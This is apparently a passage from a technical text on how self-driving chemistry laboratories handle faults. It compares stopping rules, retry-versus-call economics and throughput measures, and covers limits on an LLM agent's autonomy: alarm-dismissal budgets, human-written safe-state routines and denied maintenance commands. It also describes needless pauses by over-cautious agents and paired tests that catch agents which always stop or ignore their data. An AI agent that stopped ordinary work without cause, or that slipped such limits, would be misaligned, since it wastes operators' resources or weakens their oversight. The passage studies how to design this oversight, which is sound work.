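As an illustration, take that operator's detector, which produced about 300 false alarms and 10 real ones in 10,000 runs. Suppose an agent correctly dismissed 90% of the false alarms but wrongly dismissed 5% of the real ones. The calls would fall from five a week to one every ten or eleven days, and about a quarter of them would be real. But the agent would also dismiss a real alarm once in a little over two years. That is a very good trade-off for a faulty spectrometer, but not for a solvent leak unless something else has already removed the danger.

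The compromise is therefore right for safety-class faults but too strict for the rest. Where only data and robot time are at stake, the agent should also be able to relax a response, within a budget, if it can point to evidence that a fixed rule can check. For example, it might propose cancelling a call to the operator because the pump has reconnected, but the software would cancel the call only if the encoder confirmed the plunger's position.

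Needless pauses should be limited too. For example, an agent might be allowed two pauses a week for faults that no rule has flagged, after which it could only send messages until somebody has reviewed those pauses. If the fault threatens no one's safety, the pause could also wait until the current run is over, so that the slug isn't wasted.

### When stopping is itself the hazard

Calling one response "more cautious" than another implies that responses can be ranked from retrying up to aborting. This ranking works for deciding whether to start another run, because starting nothing is nearly always safe, but it doesn't work for controlling the devices. In the exothermic reaction described earlier, an agent that cut all power as a precaution could make the solvent boil.

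The agent cannot work out from a general rule about caution which devices to keep on. When it decides that something is wrong, the laboratory should therefore let it request a safe-state routine that people have written and tested, rather than devise its own shutdown. The routine specifies what to switch off and in which order.

Under this restriction, an agent might correctly predict that the routine would worsen a fault it was not designed to handle, yet could only call a person. The restriction is probably still the better choice until agents have a much longer record with real equipment, because a chemist can test a routine with water in advance but has no chance to test one that the agent improvises.

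A stop can also do harm beyond the agent's own campaign. On RoboChem-Flex, an agent may stop a campaign, but only a human operator with a special key may put the whole robot under maintenance. RoBridge does not let agents use this command, so that a remote caller can't take the platform out of service. Blocking new work on a shared instrument could needlessly end someone else's time-critical experiment, even if it might look like the most cautious action available.

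### Testing an agent with paired cases

Before a laboratory lets an agent dismiss any alarm, it has to know how often the agent dismisses real ones. As with an abort rule, showing that this rate is below 5% takes about 60 staged faults with no errors, so ten successes, as in the weighing test, are far too few.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the number. If half of the cases are real faults, an agent that always stops is right half the time and looks moderately competent. *Labference* proposes a better method, which uses pairs of cases that have the same goal and scene and differ only in the decisive piece of evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it responds correctly to both cases. For a silent pump, the two cases could differ only in whether the leak sensor is wet. An agent that always stops would fail every pair, as would one that always blames the cable, and one that chose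 between those two responses at random would pass a quarter of the pairs on average.

Paired cases would also reveal the weakness that Gupta and colleagues found. If the agent gives the same diagnosis after someone swaps the spectra of two runs, it isn't using the spectra.

The laboratory should repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. Commercial models change often, so retesting can become a burden. This is a reason to let an agent make fairly few decisions alone.

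### The silent pump with an agent on duty

Suppose the syringe pump stops responding at 2:06 in a laboratory that divides the work as described above. A fixed rule cuts the power to the lamp, heater and pumps at 2:07, before the agent has read anything. The agent then checks the connection log, the camera image and the last temperature readings.

If there is no leak sensor, the agent can't clear the fault, however convincing the log looks. The operator still gets the call, but can now also read in the message that the network switch restarted at 2:05 and that the bench looks dry on camera.

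If a working leak sensor and an independent thermometer have ruled out a hazard, the agent may ask for one reconnection. The software checks the plunger's position, marks the interrupted run as missing and sends a reference sample through the system. If the result is normal, the campaign continues and the operator reads about the interruption the next morning.

If the sensor is dry but the agent sees a bright patch under the pump in the camera image, it may call the operator even though no rule requires it. The patch may turn out to be a reflection of the ceiling light, in which case the call would use up one of the agent's two pauses for the week.

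## What stopping costs in throughput

A pause at 2 a.m. may save a sample, but it leaves the robot idle until somebody arrives. A laboratory has to measure the lost throughput to find out whether its stopping rules are too strict, and the usual measures can give very different results for the same campaign.

### Throughput, availability and unassisted operating time

Throughput is the number of experiments per unit of time. Availability is the share of time in which the apparatus is able to work:

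availability = running time / (running time + repair time).

Downtime after a fault includes the wait for a person, which is often much longer than the repair. Suppose a platform runs for 40 hours between faults and each fault takes half an hour to fix. With someone in the building, availability is 40 / 40.5, or 99%. If the operator also takes ten hours to arrive each time, availability drops to 40 / 50.5, or 79%.

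Unassisted operating time is how long the platform works before a person has to help. In Liu and colleagues' chromatography campaign, the agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher.

*Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes three measures for comparing laboratories on a task in which robots mix colours. One measures efficiency per sample, which lets users compare platforms that handle different numbers of samples at once. The results come from runs with one sample at a time, which needed the most coordination between robots and lasted longest.

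Other benchmarks count experiments instead of hours. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the acceleration factor, which measures how much faster an algorithm reaches a goal than a reference strategy, and the enhancement factor, which measures how much better its results are. According to Snapp and Brown, self-driving laboratories have needed 10 to 600 times fewer experiments than a grid search to reach a given performance. An acceleration factor based on experiment counts leaves out idle time, so a laboratory can score very well even if it stands idle for a week between runs.

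Throughput and unassisted operating time don't penalise hazards. A platform that pumps solvent through a cracked syringe for 100 hours even scores higher on unassisted time than one that stops after 30 hours and calls an operator. An experiment that reports a false yield still counts towards throughput. A laboratory can correct for some of this by counting only results that pass later checks. It can also publish the number of hazard alarms and the time the apparatus took to reach its safe state alongside the unassisted time.

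### Where the time went in July

The July campaign on RoboChem-Flex lasted 128 hours. According to Möller and colleagues, the platform was in use for 34 of those hours and idle for 94, including a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation. The 23 experiments in the final record took 18.2 hours of reactor and spectrometer time.

The campaign's throughput can therefore be calculated in at least three ways: 30 experiments a day counting only the time the reactor and spectrometer were working on experiments, 16 a day counting the time the platform was in use, and 4.3 a day counting all calendar time. The first figure is useful for comparing hardware, but only the last includes the effect of stopping.

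The platform was used for an average of 89 minutes per recorded experiment, although a typical run took only 40 to 60 minutes. This is probably mainly because many runs were not recorded. Möller and colleagues count seven of these, but the run numbers in their log go from R0044 to R0080, which suggests 37 runs, with 14 left out. Averaged over 37 runs, the 34 hours of platform use come to 55 minutes each, within the typical range. On that count, more than a third of the runs added nothing to the final result.

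The timestamps in the published log also make it possible to work out where most of the idle time came from:

| Last run before the stop | What went wrong | Approximate wait | How the wait ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0064, Saturday afternoon for the operator | The NMR peak was 0.015 ppm too wide | 21.5 hours | The operator ordered another attempt, which passed |
| R0068, Sunday night | The analysis software crashed | 10 hours | The operator ordered a retry, which passed |
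| R0074, Monday afternoon | The run failed before the analysis | 45 hours | The technician prepared the robot and the operator restarted the campaign |

These three waits add up to about 77 of the 94 idle hours. In the first two, the robot was working and only a decision was needed. The third began with a problem at the bench, but part of it may also have been spent waiting for a person. The name of the follow-up campaign contains the time 11:22 on Tuesday 28 July, and Óptima resumed work about 30 hours later. If the robot was ready at 11:22, preparing it took less time than the wait for someone to restart work.

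Waiting for people also took up much of the session on RAISE, the platform that measures contact angles. The robot made about 32 measurements in 2 hours and 38 minutes. At its usual rate of one per minute, measuring took about a fifth of the session. The rest went on approvals, writing and changing the campaign program, and computing suggestions. The operator had asked to approve the experiments in small batches, which is a reasonable precaution with a new system but leaves a fast instrument idle for much of the time.

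The BEAR, which tests 3D-printed structures, completed more than 25,000 experiments in two years. That averages at least 34 a day, or one every 42 minutes, including time lost to faults, refills and holidays. This average is more reliable because the campaign was much longer, but it doesn't measure how often someone had to step in. Snapp and Brown think a hands-off approach is reasonable for campaigns of a few days but increasingly unrealistic over weeks and months. A long unassisted operating time may therefore be the wrong goal for a platform like theirs.

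### The agent's campaign and the human-directed one

Möller and colleagues compare the July campaign with an earlier one on the same reaction and platform, in which a person chose the search space, the starting experiments and the end point.

| | Human-directed | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Platform time per counted run | 33 minutes | 89 minutes |
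| Reagents and solvents | €230 | €98 |
| Electricity | €3 | €4 |
| Language-model use | None | €101 |
| Total | €233 | €203 |

The agent's campaign cost 13% less, mainly because it was shorter. After spending the same €98 on reagents and solvents, the human-directed campaign had completed 18 runs and reached a yield of 63.9%, already higher than the agent's final yield. However, the agent's best conditions used less reagent per gram of product.

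Even the 13% saving depends on which runs count. The accounts include exactly enough starting material for 23 runs, so they appear to leave out the cost of unrecorded runs. Adding seven of these at €4.26 each would bring the agent's total to about €232, the same as the human-directed campaign, and adding 14 would bring it to about €262. Some failed runs may have used less material, and the human-directed campaign may also have had unrecorded runs. The accounts also leave out the operators' time, because nobody measured it. At €40 an hour, 45 extra minutes of supervision would cancel the reported saving.

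The comparison provides very little evidence about stopping rules. The two campaigns differed in their search space, starting experiments and length, and Möller and colleagues say that a single pair of campaigns cannot establish which search strategy is better. The best conditions in the human-directed campaign also needed two minutes in the reactor, compared with 14 in the agent's, which accounts for some of the difference in platform time. The operators stopped the agent's campaign after 23 experiments, so its length does not reflect a stopping rule.

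A fairer test would alternate between two stopping rules, for example on odd and even nights, and keep everything else the same. An easier test would replay the recorded faults under a different rule. Under a rule that allowed two repeats for a wide peak, the successful third attempt in July would have started on Saturday afternoon instead of Sunday afternoon. A replay gives a reasonable estimate of the time lost, but it can't show what the next runs would have produced.

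### Retry first or call first

How much a laboratory should retry before it calls someone depends on what the wait costs. Suppose that calling a person straight away costs *H* hours of robot time, because the robot stays paused until that person has dealt with the fault. A retry takes *r* hours and works with probability *s*. If it fails, the software calls the person anyway and the robot still loses *H* hours. There is also a probability *h* that the retry causes damage, which costs *D* hours of robot time to put right. The expected costs are:

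- call first: *H*
- retry first: *r* + (1 − *s*)*H* + *hD*

Retrying first is cheaper when

*sH* > *r* + *hD*.

The left side is the waiting time the retry is expected to save, and the right side is the loss from attempting it, including the expected damage.

For example, suppose a retry takes half an hour and works 80% of the time. At night, when the operator can't get to the laboratory for ten hours, the retry saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours on average and takes 0.5, so it is worth trying as long as the expected damage *hD* is below 7.5 hours. During the day, when the operator can fix the fault within half an hour, the retry saves at most 0.4 hours on average and still takes 0.5. Calling the operator at once then loses less time, even if the retry is harmless.

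If the possible damage is a broken instrument that takes 1,000 hours (about six weeks) to replace, the night-time limit on *h* is 7.5 / 1,000, or 0.75%.

In July, three of the four repeated NMR measurements passed, at roughly 0.9 hours per attempt. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99%, but even at 19% a retry would save an average of 1.9 hours of a ten-hour wait. If repeating an NMR measurement is harmless, the rule favours it over waiting for the operator.

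However, *H* should include only time the robot would have used. When R0068 crashed, seven of the night's eight planned measurements remained, which would have taken six or seven hours. A ten-hour wait therefore meant losing at most seven hours of planned work. If the vials had held enough for only two more runs, at most two hours would have been lost.

The laboratory should also recalculate after a failed attempt, because the failure makes a persistent fault more likely. If the chance of success falls from 80% to 20%, a second retry at night saves only two hours on average, and the limit on *h* drops from 0.75% to 0.15%.

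### Why the rule permits most risk when nobody is there

Dividing both sides by *D* gives the largest chance of damage at which retrying still pays:

*h* < (*sH* − *r*) / *D*.

This limit rises with the wait. With the same retry as before and possible damage of 1,000 hours, it takes these values:

| Where the operator is | Wait (*H*) | Largest permitted chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| In the building | 0.5 hours | None: call at once |
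| On call nearby | 2 hours | 0.11% |
| At home until morning | 10 hours | 0.75% |
| Away from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 8 a.m. | 62 hours | 4.9% |

On a Friday evening, the rule would permit a retry with about a one in 20 chance of destroying the instrument, because stopping would lose a weekend of instrument time. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule permits the most dangerous retries exactly when nobody could notice or limit the damage.

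Part of the problem is the assumption that *D* stays the same however long the wait. A leak found within half an hour may only need wiping up, but one that drips all weekend can ruin the pump, the electronics and the bench. If the damage grows in proportion to the wait, reaching 1,000 hours after a ten-hour wait, the permitted chance hardly rises, from 0.75% on a weeknight to 0.79% at the weekend. If the damage grows faster than the wait, the permitted chance falls as the wait gets longer.

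A fire is different because it may do most of its damage within minutes, in which case the instrument is lost whether the operator is two hours away or 62. An injury is less likely in an empty room, which is a reason to run some hazardous experiments at night. But a fire can spread to occupied rooms, and somebody has to put it out.

The other problem is that *h* is nearly always a guess. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.75% of retries cause damage takes about 400 retries without damage. At one retry a night, that would take more than a year, and the software would probably change in that time. An operator in a hurry for results can easily persuade themselves that the chance is 0.5% rather than 1%, and with a ten-hour wait, that difference is enough to change the decision from stopping to retrying.

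### Should safety-class faults have a price?

One answer is to exclude safety-class faults from the calculation, so that the software always waits for a person, however long that takes. There are good reasons to do this, since hours of robot time are a poor measure of the harm from an injury, and the person who gains from a successful retry is often not the one who would get hurt.

Every stopping threshold trades lost robot time against risk, whether or not anyone calculates the trade. Almost any fault could injure someone through a long enough chain of events, so people have to decide how unlikely an injury must be before they stop counting it. Sensors require the same kind of decision. PREVENT's gas alarm goes off at 2.5 parts per million, and a lower threshold would catch more spills but also cause more stops. A laboratory that refuses every retry with a 0.01% chance of damage loses 7.5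 hours each time this happens at night. On average, it loses 75,000 hours of robot time, or more than eight years, for each accident it prevents. Losing that much time may be reasonable to prevent a serious fire, but not to prevent a broken vial.

Every threshold does involve a trade-off, as the objection says. People can settle it during the hazard analysis, when nobody is waiting for a particular result, and then apply the same limit at every hour instead of having software recalculate it overnight. The length of the wait shouldn't affect whether the system may retry after a safety-class fault. For other faults, where the worst outcome is a lost sample or a few useless runs, the inequality is a sensible guide.

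Calculating the lost running time can even support a strict stopping rule. In the earlier example, the detector has a 3% false-alarm rate and there is one real hazard in every 1,000 hourly runs. If every alarm stops the platform until somebody checks it, and staff check alarms immediately but work only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, the platform runs for about 73% of the week and loses 45 hours. Three quarters of that loss falls at weekends, because an alarm on Friday night stops the platform until Monday.

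That is a heavy loss, but the platform also stops for a real hazard about once every eight weeks, so it loses roughly 380 hours for each real hazard. If an unattended hazard would waste 1,000 hours on average, the strict rule is worth keeping for throughput alone. If it would waste only 100 hours and endanger nobody, the rule is too strict.

### Making stops cheaper

The calculations so far assume a fixed apparatus and rota, but a laboratory can change both. Doing so often helps more than adjusting a threshold, because it can reduce lost time without increasing the danger.

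**Safer runs at night**

The laboratory can run its more hazardous experiments during the day and the others at night. For the exothermic reaction described earlier, that could mean keeping every night run below the limit of 0.3 moles of unreacted reagent.

The optimiser can also take ordinary faults into account. Möller and colleagues suggest that it should consider how long an experiment occupies the instrument, and sometimes prefer a short, moderately informative run to a much longer one. A natural extension is to add the expected wait after a fault:

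score = expected gain / (*t* + *pH*),

where *t* is the length of the run in hours and *p* the probability that it stops the platform. Suppose experiment A has an expected gain of 4 percentage points and a 10% chance of clogging the reactor, while B has an expected gain of 3 points and a 1% chance. Both take an hour. With a daytime wait of half an hour, A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.0, so A goes first. With a ten-hour wait at night, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.7, so B goes first and A waits until morning.

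This score covers only lost time. The limit on hazards must stay separate, so that a high expected gain can't make a dangerous run acceptable. The optimiser may run out of useful low-hazard experiments before morning. The robot could then spend the rest of the night on reference samples and repeats, which would give the laboratory a better estimate of how much its measurements vary.

**Spare devices and sensors**

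A spare pump lets the campaign continue after a plunger seizes, if the software can isolate the broken pump. It doesn't help if a thick mixture would clog both pumps, and it doesn't justify continuing after a leak. Spare reagents are cheaper than a spare pump. If the trouble in July came from stock solutions running low, switching to a second vial of each at a set volume might have prevented it. If the solutions had degraded, a second vial prepared on the same day would probably have degraded too.

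Spare sensors can improve safety and throughput at the same time. The table uses the same detector and working hours as before, on the assumption that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Hazards caught | Time running |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 97% | 73% |
| One detector, plus a short visit at noon on Saturday and Sunday | 97% | 84% |
| Two detectors that must agree | 94% | 97% |
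| Three detectors, of which any two must agree | 99.7% | 95% |

Unlike a system with one detector, a system with three can ignore a false alarm from one of them and still respond when one misses a hazard. This benefit shrinks quickly if the detectors share a weakness.

**Pauses that can resume**

The length of a stop also depends on how much work restarting takes. Correcting a vial layout in the middle of a run, as RoBridge allows, takes less work than resubmitting runs after a crash. If restarting takes five minutes instead of two hours, the software can reasonably stop on weaker evidence.

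People are also more willing to stop a robot when doing so disrupts little work. RoBridge's maintenance hold blocks new work without failing any runs, and releasing it returns the robot to its earlier phase. Möller and colleagues want staff to be able to use the hold liberally, whenever they open the enclosure. If the same command ended a three-day campaign, someone would eventually reach into the machine without issuing it.

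**Faster answers**

A second contact, a weekend visit or a colleague in another time zone shortens the wait. With remote repair, which Wu and colleagues tested with a robot arm, the operator doesn't have to travel to the laboratory, but still has to see the message first. A shorter wait also reduces the risk that the retry rule permits. In the earlier example, a response within two hours instead of ten lowers the largest permitted chance of damage from 0.75% to 0.11%.

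Operators can often make decisions about data in advance. In July, after the long wait over the wide NMR peak, the operator allowed up to three retries for that kind of failure. If the operator had decided this on Friday, when the campaign began, the robot could have gained most of a day without any change to its safety limits.
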